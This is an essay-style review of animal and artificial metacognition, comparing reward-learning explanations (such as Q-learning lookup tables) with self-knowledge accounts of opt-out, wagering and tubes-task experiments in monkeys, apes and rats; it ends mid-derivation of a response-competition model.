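# Model-free and model-based metacognition: whether adaptive memory search and information seeking show self-knowledge

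## Being ignorant, acting on ignorance and knowing that one is ignorant

Metacognition is cognition that monitors or controls one's own cognition. For example, a student may notice that they have not understood a chapter and read it again. Psychologists have mostly studied metacognition in people, who can report what they know and how sure they are. Other animals cannot, so researchers give them tasks that reward acting differently when they do not know the answer, but disagree about what success shows. The same disagreement arises over artificial agents, some of which search, ask or abstain when they are likely to be wrong.

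In one of these tasks, a monkey faces two opaque tubes, one of which holds food. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review by Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), describes a version that Rosati and Santos ran with free-ranging rhesus macaques. Monkeys that had watched the experimenter put the food in tended to go straight to the correct tube, while those that hadn't seen this tended to walk first to a spot where they could look into both. The difference is one of degree, since apes and rhesus macaques sometimes look even when they have seen where the food is (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024, *Metacognition in Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*).

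Describing the monkey that bends down to look as knowing that it does not know combines three different claims. The first is that the monkey lacks information, because nothing in its memory settles whether the food is on the left or the right. This is true of every monkey whose view was blocked, including one that grabs a tube at random. The second is that the lack changes what the monkey does, so that it looks when it is ignorant and reaches when it is not. The comparison between the two groups of monkeys directly supports this claim. The third and strongest is that the monkey represents the lack, meaning that some state inside the monkey is about its own not knowing and helps to produce the look.

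According to Subias and colleagues, the psychologist Josef Perner argues that metacognition is hard to detect from behaviour mainly because it is hard to tell being in a state from knowing that one is in it. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers has likewise argued that ignorance can cause something without anything representing the ignorance. In the same way, lack of sleep makes a driver slow to brake, whether or not the driver thinks about being tired.

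In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers gives an example closer to laboratory experiments, in which an animal may either take a memory test or decline it. The animal could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever its memory image shows. This rule is about the screen. A person who had followed the same rule might say afterwards that she took the test whenever she could remember the picture. Her explanation is about her memory, but it doesn't prove that the rule she followed was too. Anyone following the rule must still register whether they have a memory image at all, and philosophers disagree about whether registering this already amounts to representing one's own memory.

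### Monitoring, control and representation

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the word "metacognition", which researchers often describe as "cognition about cognition". He had also coined "metamemory", as the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) recounts, for Joseph Hart's 1965 findings on what Hart called memory monitoring. Flavell took it as obvious that a feeling of knowing, the sense that an item one has not yet retrieved is in memory, is a judgement about what one knows, and hence represents a state of knowledge. Proust objects to defining metacognition as representing cognition, because theory and experiment should settle whether it does.

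Most researchers start from the framework that Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. It divides cognition into an object level, where reading, memorising and recalling take place, and a meta level that supervises it. Information flows between the levels in both directions, through monitoring and control, which Nelson and Narens compare to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. In monitoring, the meta level receives information about the state of the object level. In control, the meta level starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. Control alone returns no information, so a system that had only control could never detect whether its actions had worked. The meta level also contains a model of the object level, while the object level has no model of the meta level.

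Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, explains the division through the example of a student preparing for an exam, which Nelson and Narens also use. At the object level, the student reads, connects the material with what she already remembers and tries to memorise it. Meanwhile, she keeps track of how this is going and adjusts it. In Nelson and Narens's account, she sets herself a level of mastery based on the kind of test she expects and how much she thinks she will forget before it. She judges how well she has learned each item and stops studying it when her judgement reaches that level.

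The judgement that stops her need not be accurate. In one experiment by Nelson and Narens, people were told to study each item until they were certain they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49 per cent of the items. Their monitoring was poor, yet it still determined when they stopped studying. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained rather than assuming the reports are true, much as an optician might study a telescope for its distortions.

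Their framework requires a model, but many researchers who study animals use a less demanding definition of metacognition. Some count a process as metacognitive if it controls other processes. Carruthers and Williams (2019) reply in *Comparative Metacognition* that, in the literature on humans, a metacognitive process must also be about other processes. Their counterexample is attention, which controls perception, though nobody thinks that attending to a sound is metacognition. There are also intermediate positions. Subias and colleagues distinguish declarative metacognition, which uses concepts and language to ascribe mental states to oneself, from procedural metacognition, which works through feelings of knowing, uncertainty or confidence and needs no such concepts. Proust defends the procedural kind, and the two sides disagree partly over whether it counts as metacognition.

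A first-order state is about the world, like the thought that the food is in the left tube. A meta-representation represents a mental state or process, one's own or somebody else's. In Carruthers and Williams's example, "the left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought, and "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a meta-representation. A meta-representation may be quite crude. A creature might represent its own uncertainty without classing it as uncertainty, or as anything mental, just as a walker who sees a bear as a dark shape among the trees and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about a bear without recognising it as one.

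A self-model is much more than this, because it is a structured representation of one's own mind that supports predictions about what one knows or would do. Nelson and Narens's student has one. She has what they call a library of strategies, with an estimate of how quickly each strategy will get each kind of material into her memory. O'Neill (2025) describes metacognition in general as querying such a model. For instance, to judge how sure one is that a stimulus was there, one might ask whether one could perceive it if it appeared again. A monkey with a self-model could predict, as the experimenter raised a screen, that it would not know where the food was.

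### Two meanings of "model-free"

The phrase "model-free" comes into this debate from two directions, and the model that is missing differs between them.

In research on learning from reward, the missing model is a model of the environment. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe a method by which an agent learns to act well by experiencing what follows from its actions, with no need to build a map of its surroundings. The agent keeps a number Q(x, a) for every state x and every action a it could take there. The number estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it takes that action and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects one number:

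Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ V(y)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, y is the state it has landed in, and V(y) is the largest number it has stored for any action in y. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Watkins and Dayan prove that, with bounded rewards, the stored numbers converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and α shrinks at a suitable pace. The agent then only needs to take the action with the highest number, and it can do this without ever having learned which state an action leads to.

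A model-based learner instead estimates the reward each action brings and the probability of each state that may follow, then computes the best course of action from these estimates. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, contrasts a rat that has learned a fixed sequence of turns with one that has a cognitive map of the maze. The learned route is useless once an obstacle blocks it, but a rat with a map can also use it for paths it has never taken. The distinction between model-free and model-based learning is less sharp than the names suggest. Watkins and Dayan note that an agent that repeatedly learns from its remembered episodes will, in the limit, choose as if it had computed its actions from a model of those episodes.

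Carruthers and Williams call metacognition "model-free" when it represents one of a creature's own mental states or processes without even a simple self-model. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* gives the example of a neural signal that grows when an animal fails to recognise something. On this account, the signal represents the animal's ignorance, even though the animal has no concept of knowing.

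The two distinctions are independent, and one can imagine an agent for each combination. The examples in the table are constructed.

| | Represents a state of its own, without a self-model | Has a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the value of actions, without a model of the environment | An animal has an internal signal of ignorance, and reward has taught it to look when the signal is strong | A student predicts from her picture of her own memory that she will forget a word, and reviews it because reviewing after such predictions has paid off |
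| Plans with a learned model of the environment | An animal has the same signal, and works out from its knowledge of the room where to stand in order to see into the tubes | A student predicts what she will forget, and works out from the exam timetable which evenings to spend on it |

Both columns apply only to agents that represent something about themselves. But an agent may search at the right moments without representing anything about itself, so evidence for model-free learning is not evidence for model-free metacognition.

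### A lookup table for the two tubes

The following example is constructed too. An agent plays the two-tube game many times and learns by the update above. Food is worth 1, an empty tube is worth 0, and looking costs 0.2 in effort and delay. Set γ to 1, so that waiting has no further cost. Before each choice the agent is in one of three states, and after long training its stored values are these:

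| State | Choose left | Choose right | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Saw left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Saw right | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The 0.8 in the top row is the value that looking approaches as the agent learns. Suppose the agent has already learned that choosing left after "saw left" is worth 1, its value for looking after "saw nothing" is still 0, and α is 0.5. It looks, which carries a penalty of 0.2, and sees food on the left. The update sets the value of looking to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.2 + 1) = 0.4. The next two looks raise it to 0.6 and then 0.7, and further looks bring it closer to 0.8. Guessing yields a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its value drifts towards 0.5.

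An agent that takes the action with the highest value in each row looks when it has seen nothing and chooses at once when it has seen the food. It behaves as if it knew when it was ignorant, but the entries are values of actions, and none of them describes the agent. The row label "saw nothing" is there for the reader, and the agent would learn the same values if the rows were called 1, 2 and 3. It only needs to be in one internal state when it has seen the food and another when it has not, and that is the difference between having information and lacking it. Whether an internal state that reliably accompanies ignorance and leads to looking also represents ignorance depends on what one requires of a representation.

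Nelson and Narens argue that the meta level must contain a model of the object level, citing Conant and Ashby's demonstration that a system needs a model of a process to steer that process towards a goal. Yet the agent with the table steers its trials to the best attainable result without anything we would ordinarily call a model, either of the tubes or of itself. We could stretch the word "model" to cover any reliable mapping from situations to responses, but then a thermostat has one too, and the requirement is no longer informative about self-knowledge.

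The agent cannot carry its strategy to a task in which it has learned no values. If the experimenter replaces the tubes with three cups, the agent treats them as a new state. The row for that state holds its initial values, and if these are all zero, the agent has no more reason to look under the cups than to pick one blindly. It must learn from scratch that looking is worthwhile. The agent is also slow to adapt when the penalty for looking changes in the old task. If the penalty rises to 0.6, looking is worth only 0.4 and guessing becomes the better choice, but the agent will keep looking until enough looks at the new penalty have lowered the stored 0.8 to below 0.5. A planner that knew the new penalty would switch at once, and to do so it would need a model of the game but not of itself.

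Even an animal that carries its strategy over to new tasks may not know anything about its own mind. Many learners estimate values from features that states share instead of keeping a separate table row for each state, though Watkins and Dayan's guarantee of correct values does not extend to them. Such a learner might look under the cups because a screen went up beforehand, as it did with the tubes. Transfer is therefore evidence against a learner that uses only a table, but how strongly it supports metacognition depends on what the old and new tasks share. The interesting cases are those in which the tasks share no visible cue, only the fact that the subject does not know the answer.

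## Declining a hard test, and how far reward learning explains it

In an opt-out test, a subject can turn down a trial and take a small or certain outcome instead. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe one that Beran, Smith and colleagues gave to two rhesus monkeys in 2006. A screen shows up to nine circles, and the monkey judges whether there are more or fewer than a set number, which changes between phases of the experiment. It answers by moving a cursor with a joystick to an M for "more" or an L for "less". A correct answer earns one food pellet, and an error brings a 20-second wait. The monkey can also move the cursor to a question mark, which earns no food but starts the next trial without a wait.

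Carruthers and Williams report that in experiments of this kind, most macaques opt out more often as the discrimination gets harder. Because the number changes, a monkey can't do this just by learning that, say, five circles are difficult. Five circles are harder to judge against four than against eight.

### When declining pays

Let a correct answer be worth 1, let an error cost c, and let declining pay r. If the subject's chance of answering correctly is p, taking the test is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. The subject does better by taking it when

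p − (1 − p)c > r, which means p > (r + c)/(1 + c).

In the circles experiment r is 0, so the threshold is c/(1 + c). A guess between "more" and "less" is right half the time, so declining can earn the monkey more food only if c is above 1, meaning that the monkey loses more than one pellet during the wait. This is quite possible. A monkey that usually earned nine pellets a minute would lose three during a 20-second wait. That makes c equal to 3 and the threshold 0.75, so the monkey would get more food by declining whenever its chance of being right was below 75 per cent.

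Beran and colleagues wanted the question mark to carry no reward, so that the monkeys could not simply have learned to like it. But Crystal and Foote simulated the experiment with its actual pellets and waits, varying how attractive the question mark was. They found that the simulated animal earned the most food per minute at a particular level of attractiveness, so the schedule indirectly rewarded the monkeys for opting out at the right moments.

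To follow the rule, an animal needs a signal that varies with p. A judgement about its own mind would be enough, but so would much simpler signals.

### Declining without a variable for uncertainty

In a hypothetical experiment, a subject has to say whether a pattern is dense or sparse, and the two kinds are equally common. On each trial, the sensory evidence is a single number, x, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for dense patterns or −1 for sparse ones. The subject answers "dense" if x is positive and "sparse" if x is negative. When it may decline, it does so if x is between −0.5 and 0.5.

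When the pattern is dense, x is positive with a probability of about 84 per cent, which is the subject's accuracy when it must answer. x exceeds 0.5 with a probability of 69.1 per cent and falls below −0.5 with a probability of 6.7 per cent. The subject therefore takes 75.8 per cent of these trials and is right on about 91 per cent of them (69.1/75.8). The figures for sparse patterns are the same by symmetry.

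| | Share of trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, if the subject must answer | 100% | 84% |
| Trials the subject takes when it may decline | 76% | 91% |
| Trials it declines, if it had to answer them | 24% | 62% |

For any x, the chance that the answer is correct is 1/(1 + e^(−2|x|)), which is 73 per cent at the cutoff of 0.5. This cutoff is therefore best when the threshold (r + c)/(1 + c) is 0.73, for instance when an error loses as much as a correct answer gains and the reward for declining is 0.46. In that case, the option to decline raises the subject's average reward per trial from 0.68 to 0.74.

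The subject has evidence about the pattern and two fixed cutoffs, but no variable that means "I am uncertain". The distance of x from zero is a confidence signal, because it varies with the probability that the answer is correct, but the subject uses it only to choose among three responses.

Yet this subject would pass the standard test for metacognition in animals. According to Crystal and Foote, researchers had relied since 1999 on two criteria from Inman and Shettleworth. An animal should decline more often as the task gets harder. It should also be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on forced ones, and this advantage should grow with difficulty. If the averages in the example are moved to +2 and −2, the task becomes easier. The subject then declines only 6 per cent of trials, and having the choice raises its accuracy only from 98 to 99 per cent. In the original, harder task,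 it declines more often and having the choice improves its accuracy more.

The second criterion rules out the possibility that the subject declines at random, or responds only to some feature of the screen unrelated to how well it saw the pattern. A subject that declined 24 per cent of trials in either way would still get 84 per cent of the rest right. The advantage therefore shows that the decision to decline draws on the evidence the subject has on that trial, but not that the subject represents having that evidence.

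### Hampton's memory test

A monkey that declines to judge circles still has them in front of it, but in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001), two monkeys had to choose whether to take a memory test before it appeared. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, and the picture then disappeared for a while. After this delay, the monkey could take or decline the test on two-thirds of trials and had to take it on the rest. The test showed the picture again among distractors. Touching the right picture earned a peanut, touching a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than a peanut.

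Hampton used the same four pictures throughout a day, and the monkey had to pick the one it had seen most recently, so merely recognising a picture was little help. A guess among the four is right a quarter of the time. If the only penalty for an error is missing the peanut, a monkey that has forgotten does better by declining the test whenever it values a pellet more than a quarter of a peanut.

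Crystal and Foote reproduce the results from one of the monkeys at delays from 12.5 to 200 seconds. The monkey declined more often after longer delays, and it was more accurate on tests it chose than on tests it had to take, particularly when the delay was long. If it had only learned to decline after long waits, its accuracy at any given delay should have been the same on chosen and forced tests.

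Hampton also inserted some trials on which no picture appeared, and the monkeys tended to decline them. The monkeys had trained with a single delay until then, so they could not have learned that long delays go with failure. A monkey can notice that a picture is missing, but a missing picture had never before been a cue for declining.

In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (2019), Hampton distinguishes public signals, which an onlooker could also observe, from private ones, which only the animal can detect. The delay and the pictures on the screen are public. While the screen is empty, the presence or absence of the memory may be one of the few signals the monkey can still use. Hampton finds responses to such private signals particularly interesting because they seem to reflect thinking about thinking.

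Later experiments support the idea that monkeys have some basis for judging their memory before the test appears. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) reports on six male rhesus monkeys that judged their memory either during the delay or with the test in view. One task favoured working memory, which the monkey must keep active during the delay, and the other favoured familiarity, which the sight of a picture triggers. The judgements were accurate at both times in both tasks, and most accurate in the familiarity task when the test was in view. Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, also looked for the separate memory signals that control such judgements. Hampton cites their work for the finding that the option to decline a test improves monkeys'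 accuracy more when they can see the test. An animal that sees the pictures can use how familiar they look, or how hard it is to choose between them, but before the test it has to rely on what it has kept in memory.

### Models that learn when to decline

The subject in the constructed example started with its cutoffs, but an animal could learn them from reward. Suppose it stores a strength V for each response to each impression of the stimulus and updates it by Q-learning. Each trial ends with its outcome R, so the update reduces to V ← V + α(R − V). If R is 1 for a correct answer and −c for an error, the strength of a response that is right with probability p settles around p − (1 − p)c, and the strength of declining settles around r. An animal that always makes the strongest response therefore follows the rule above for declining without ever calculating p.

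Le Pelley's associative model learns in roughly this way, by recording which responses to which stimuli have brought reward. In the behavioural economic model of Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, which also uses familiar learning principles, an animal chooses among responses according to the payoff each has brought for similar-looking stimuli. Both models can produce behaviour that meets the two classic criteria. The animal declines ambiguous stimuli most often because responding to them has led to more errors. It is also more accurate on the trials it accepts, because the same stimulus looks a little different each time and the animal tends to decline when its impression is misleading or unclear.

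A still simpler model comes from Smith and colleagues (2008), who did much of the research on opt-out tests. Crystal and Foote explain that in this model, past reward has made the opt-out response mildly attractive, and equally so for every stimulus, so the animal doesn't need to learn which stimuli to decline. The strengths of the two main responses are highest for the easiest stimuli and decay exponentially towards the middle of the range. Near the middle, they drop below the constant strength of the opt-out response, so the animal opts out. Simulations of this model also meet both criteria.

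To explain Hampton's results, Crystal and Foote replace the range of stimuli with a memory trace that fades during the delay. On their account, the monkey declines the test once the trace is weak enough. If no picture appears on a trial, the latest trace comes from the previous trial and has had even longer to fade, so the monkey should decline then too. They argue that responding to the trace isn't metacognition just because the trace is internal. All representations are internal, so if responding to one were enough, choosing the right picture would also count as metacognition.

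But the memory version needs an additional step. When Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test, the four pictures were not on the screen, so none of them could attract a response. A strong memory trace had to make the monkey touch the symbol for taking the test. A monkey can learn this because taking the test with a strong trace has usually led to a peanut. The cue for the learned response is then the strength of the monkey's own memory. Reward learning is therefore compatible with Hampton's private signals, and may be how the monkey learned to use them.

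Crystal and Foote conclude that the accepted criteria are inadequate and that simpler mechanisms can explain the existing opt-out experiments, including their own with rats. They place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a more complex explanation, citing Morgan's canon, the principle that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it.

Their argument shows that the simpler mechanism is sufficient, but not that animals use it. In the constructed example, one can describe the subject as comparing the strengths of three responses, or as placing two confidence criteria at −0.5 and 0.5. Both descriptions give the same choice on every trial, so choice data alone can't favour either, however well a model fits. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change the experiment so that they predict different results.

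### Delayed feedback, new tasks and wagers

If monkeys decline hard tests because particular responses have led to errors, it should matter whether they can tell which response led to which outcome. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2006) made this difficult by delaying and reordering the feedback. Their monkeys judged whether a display of dots was sparse or dense, and could opt out. Crystal and Foote report that food and 20-second penalties came only after every fourth trial, with all the food before all the penalties. The monkeys still learned the discrimination, and one opted out most often near the middle of the density range.

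Delaying feedback makes this kind of learning harder but doesn't prevent it. A learner could credit each of the four responses in a block with the block's average outcome. If a response is worth v on average and the other three are worth m each, its credit averages (v + 3m)/4. A better response therefore still receives more credit, though the difference in credit is only a quarter of the difference in value. The learner must remember all four responses, and it needs more trials because the other outcomes add noise, but it will eventually rank the responses correctly.

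Crystal and Foote reply instead that the monkeys' tendencies to answer "sparse" and "dense" must have been weaker in the middle of the range, whatever the feedback, because the monkeys were clearly less accurate there than at the ends. The monkeys had also earned food in earlier experiments by moving the joystick down, the same movement they now used to opt out. A mild liking for that movement would be enough to make them opt out in the middle. This explanation is plausible for these monkeys, but it is hard to test because nearly every laboratory monkey has been rewarded for something similar.

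Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested in several ways whether six monkeys' use of the decline response would generalise to new tasks, and it did. Several other experiments have also found transfer, though Hampton says only that monkeys generalise "at least weakly". Le Pelley's learner, which relies on a lookup table, would have to start again with new stimuli unless they were similar to the old ones. An animal that fits Smith's 2008 model has a constant, mild attraction to the opt-out, so it would decline in the new task wherever its other responses were weak. Transfer to dissimilar stimuli therefore counts strongly against Le Pelley's kind of learner but only weakly against Smith's model.

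In a wagering experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, rhesus monkeys answered first and expressed confidence afterwards. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the procedure. A monkey saw six pictures one after another and then nine at once, only one of which had been among the six. It touched the picture it took to be familiar and then chose one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if the answer was correct and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence symbol more often after correct answers than after errors.

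A monkey bets after it has answered, which rules out simple response competition, the explanation that the animal opts out only because no other response wins. The monkey could still have learned to respond to the strength of the evidence. The subject in the constructed example could bet high whenever x was at least 0.5 away from zero. It would then be right on 91 per cent of its high bets and 62 per cent of its low ones, with no more self-knowledge than before. It could also bet low when it had hesitated, as an onlooker who saw the hesitation might.

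"Go when you know" tests replace the symbols with movement. In the version that *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes, an animal completes a test and must then go to another place before it gets any feedback, or it will miss the reward for a correct answer. Leaving early is a bet that the answer was right. Chimpanzees' movements reflect their accuracy after little training, so experimenters don't have to reward them hundreds of times to teach them what a symbol means. This removes one source of associations. But an animal that goes to collect food after a confident answer could still be responding to strong evidence about the test.

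Other experiments are harder to explain with a single response strength. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017), whose work Hampton discusses, found that monkeys bet more confidently with high-contrast pictures than with low-contrast ones, although contrast did not affect accuracy. If the same strength determined both the answer and the bet, a change that affected the bets should also affect the answers. The monkeys must have used some information for betting that they did not use in the same way for answering.

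Smith and colleagues found another difference in 2013 by giving monkeys a second task that competed for their mental resources. According to Hampton, the extra load impaired the monkeys' judgements about whether to opt out more than their discrimination. This is hard to explain if opting out is just a third learned response alongside "sparse" and "dense". Hampton infers that the two kinds of judgement are substantially distinct. However, the result doesn't show what the opt-out judgement is about, since weighing the likely outcomes of three actions also takes effort.

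Memory for order is also hard to explain with Crystal and Foote's fading trace. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, tested monkeys' memory for the order in which they had seen two pictures. The monkeys were less accurate, and declined more often, when fewer pictures had come between the two. They were also more accurate on tests they chose than on forced ones. The strength of each memory is not enough to explain this, because a monkey might remember both pictures and still not know which came first. A reward-learning model could instead use the difference between the two traces as the cue for declining. That cue would be the evidence for the answer the test requires, not just a weak memory.

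### What the rats had to gain

Foote and Crystal's (2007) experiment with three rats looks similar, but its payoffs were unusual. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long by pressing one of two levers. Before the levers became available, it could take or decline the test. A correct answer earned six pellets, an error none, and declining three. The rats declined more often when the duration was near the middle of the range, and their accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty when they were forced to take the test than when they chose to.

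With these payoffs, c is 0 and r is 3/6, so the threshold is one half. A rat that presses a lever at random is right half the time, so a rat gains nothing on average by declining even the hardest noise, unless it would otherwise do worse than chance. The rats may have preferred three certain pellets to an even chance of six, or they may have found the decline response attractive in itself, and neither preference requires self-knowledge.

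Crystal and Foote agree that Smith's 2008 model applies to these data. Ten years later, Hampton still cited the experiment, along with a newer one, as comparatively strong evidence for metacognition in rats. He found the evidence for pigeons weaker. This is a problem for the simplest reward explanation, because pigeons learn readily from reward and should do well too if an opt-out test required nothing more. But Hampton points out that species may also differ in how well a particular test suits them, so a failure could come from the method.

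### Risk without association

Carruthers and Williams also reject the associative explanations. They accept that monkeys make flexible decisions under executive control, but argue that a monkey can do this in an opt-out test by thinking only about the world. When people decide without putting their reasoning into words, they imagine their possible actions and the likely results, and respond emotionally to those results. A monkey shown a difficult pattern could foresee that either answer will probably lead to a boring wait, while the opt-out leads straight to the next trial. It would then prefer the opt-out because the alternatives look risky.

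An animal that anticipates outcomes should adjust to a longer penalty at once, like the planner in the two-tube game, whereas one that relies on stored response strengths would adjust more slowly. It is much harder to distinguish an animal that appraises risk from one that monitors its uncertainty, since both would adjust immediately.

Carruthers and Williams cite studies of capuchin monkeys in support of their account. In 2009, Beran, Smith and colleagues reported that capuchins, unlike macaques, did not make good use of the opt-out, which seemed to separate species that have metacognition from species that lack it. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk, partly because of how they forage. In 2016, Beran, Perdue, Church and Smith made the task riskier by having capuchins choose among six items instead of two, so that guessing succeeded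 less than 20 per cent of the time. The capuchins then began to opt out adaptively.

The decision rule shows how the same animal could behave in both ways. Suppose that a penalty bothers a capuchin half as much as a reward pleases it, so that c is 0.5, and that opting out earns nothing. The capuchin should then opt out only when its chance of being right is below one third. With two items, it should never opt out, because a blind guess is right half the time. With six, a blind guess has only a one in six chance, so it should opt out of the hardest trials. The failure in 2009 is therefore poor evidence that capuchins lack an ability. But the success in 2016 fits every account on which rewards and penalties matter. A capuchin that had learned the values of its responses would behave this way, and so would one that knew it was unsure but also knew when guessing was worthwhile. *Metacognition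 in nonhuman primates* still regards whether capuchins are metacognitive as an open question.

Carruthers applies the same reasoning to Hampton's memory test. He argues that the monkey needs a memory but doesn't need to monitor it. If it remembers the picture, it can expect to find that picture on the test and get a peanut. If it remembers nothing, it has no such expectation, and the certain pellet looks better. The monkey doesn't need to notice a gap in its memory on the trials without a picture either, because it may decline just because nothing leads it to expect a peanut.

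Hampton answers that an onlooker who saw only the choice screen couldn't predict what the monkey would do on a particular trial, because the signal that decides it is private. He doesn't claim that all of the monkeys' successes work this way, and he expects their judgements to draw on several signals, some of them public. Smith and colleagues emphasise that opting out takes effort and that macaques behave much like people on these tests, who say they opted out because they were uncertain.

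These answers work better against the idea that the monkey has simply learned a reaction to the screen than against Carruthers' account. He can accept that the signal is private and that using it takes effort, and still hold that the monkey represents only a picture and the prospect of a peanut. His account also allows for memories that come in degrees, since a monkey with a faint memory could treat it as only fairly likely that a certain picture was on the screen, and this likelihood is still about the screen. For Hampton, a choice can count as metacognition if it depends on a private signal of whether the memory is there. Carruthers also requires the monkey to represent the memory, but a monkey that did so would take and decline the same tests as one that didn't.

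## Looking before choosing

In an information-seeking test, the subject can look, ask or see the answer again before it chooses, whereas a monkey that declines a test learns nothing more about the answer. The best known of these tests is the tubes task, which Call and Carpenter gave to chimpanzees, orangutans and young children in 2001. An experimenter hid food or a sticker in one of two tubes, in the subject's view on half of the trials and out of view on the rest (Marsh, 2019, *The Information-Seeking Paradigm*). On every trial, the subject could look into the tubes before choosing but did not have to. Apes and children both looked significantly more often when they had not seen the item being hidden.

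Animals look for food anyway, so the task needs much less training than an opt-out test, where a monkey first has to learn what declining does. Hampton, Zivin and Murray adapted it for rhesus monkeys in 2004, using four tubes instead of two and letting the monkey choose only one, as *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* explains. A blind choice is right a quarter of the time instead of half, so looking first improves the monkey's chances more. Like the apes, the monkeys looked more when they had not seen where the food was.

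*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) gives detailed looking rates for ten free-ranging monkeys tested with four tubes. On "obvious" trials, the experimenter put her finger into only one tube. On "ambiguous" trials, she passed the food from hand to hand, put her fingers into all four tubes and discreetly left the food in one. She also varied the effort of looking, by raising or lowering the tubes, and the reward, which was a peanut or a less popular piece of carrot or sweet potato. The table gives the average share of trials on which the monkeys looked.

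| | Obvious | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to look, carrot or sweet potato | 56% | 92% |
| Hard to look, carrot or sweet potato | 29% | 73% |
| Easy to look, peanut | 54% | 92% |
| Hard to look, peanut | 37% | 69% |

Overall, the monkeys looked on 82 per cent of ambiguous trials and 44 per cent of obvious ones. When they chose without looking, they found the food on 99 per cent of obvious trials but only 25 per cent of ambiguous ones, as expected from guessing. The difference in looking rates is more informative than the 44 per cent by itself, because the experimenter set the height of the tubes at each session so that the monkey would look on some trials but not all.

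Over repeated trials, an animal can learn when looking is useful. To prevent this, Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, gave each of 120 monkeys a single decision in one of four conditions. The food went either into one of two tubes or into one end of a single tube, and the monkey either saw where it went or did not. The two tubes formed a V, so a monkey standing in the middle, at the point, could look into both. Going to the middle of the single tube revealed nothing. Rosati and Santos report that monkeys that had not seen where the food went tended to go to the middle of the V, but only occasionally to the middle of the single tube. Equal attraction to left and right therefore does not explain why they went to the middle of the V.

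Rosati and Santos conclude that the monkeys used information about their own knowledge. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* is more cautious, because the design does not adequately control for other explanations. The monkeys had no experience with the tubes, but they had presumably spent much of their lives looking for food in places they could not see into from where they stood.

### Searching until food appears

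One explanation is that an animal that doesn't know where to find food explores until it sees some, then goes to get it. This general search account predicts that an animal will look more often when it hasn't seen the food being hidden, and that once it starts searching, it will continue until it sees the food. But on 17 to 34 per cent of trials, depending on the species, Call and Carpenter's apes looked only into the empty tube and then chose the other one.

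Call found further evidence against general search in 2010 by shaking the baited tube so that the food rattled. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, apes that could use the sound to locate the food looked less often when they heard it. An animal that searches until it sees food should have kept looking. But an ape may simply have come to believe, from the rattle, that the food was in that tube, and it could act on that belief without judging what it knew.

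Monkeys are less willing than apes to act on an inference. When the Japanese macaques had looked into three empty tubes, they usually looked into the fourth as well, and only four of the ten ever skipped it. Marsh reports that all the species tested can find food by exclusion, but only great apes, and not all of them, have used such an inference to avoid an unnecessary look. She asks whether monkeys know only what they have seen, while apes also know what they have inferred. Monkeys may instead trust an inference less than what they see. If looking takes little effort, a monkey that is only fairly sure about the last tube has good reason to check.

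Perner has suggested that animals look because they enjoy the sight of food. If that were the only reason, they would look about as often whether or not they had seen the food being hidden, and they don't. But it might still explain the unnecessary looks. Subias and colleagues tested this by giving nine of their macaques a single tube that the monkeys knew contained food, and making them wait ten seconds before they could take it. The monkeys looked inside on 25 per cent of trials with the less popular food and on 53 per cent with a peanut, so they had some urge to see the food.

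Yet the monkeys that looked most into the single tube were not the ones that had looked most on obvious trials with four tubes. For the less popular food, the correlation was strongly negative (−0.76). Subias and colleagues suggest that impulsive monkeys may look when they have to wait but grab a tube when they can. The correlation comes from eight monkeys, and an urge to see food could contribute to every monkey's unnecessary looks without explaining why some looked more than others.

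### Response competition

Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), illustrates response competition with a rat in a maze. A rat that knows where the food is will probably go straight there rather than explore elsewhere. In the tubes task, a monkey can't reach for a tube and look into it at the same time. If it remembers where the food went, its strong urge to reach for that tube overrides a weaker urge to look. If it doesn't remember, it has no strong urge to reach for any tube, so the urge to look has time to take effect without anything in the monkey having to register that a memory is missing.

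A simple constructed model shows how much this could explain. Suppose that each urge works like a timer that goes off at a random moment, and the monkey acts on whichever goes off first. If the timer for looking has an average rate of ℓ and the timer for reaching a rate of ρ, the chance that the monkey looks is

ℓ/(ℓ + ρ).

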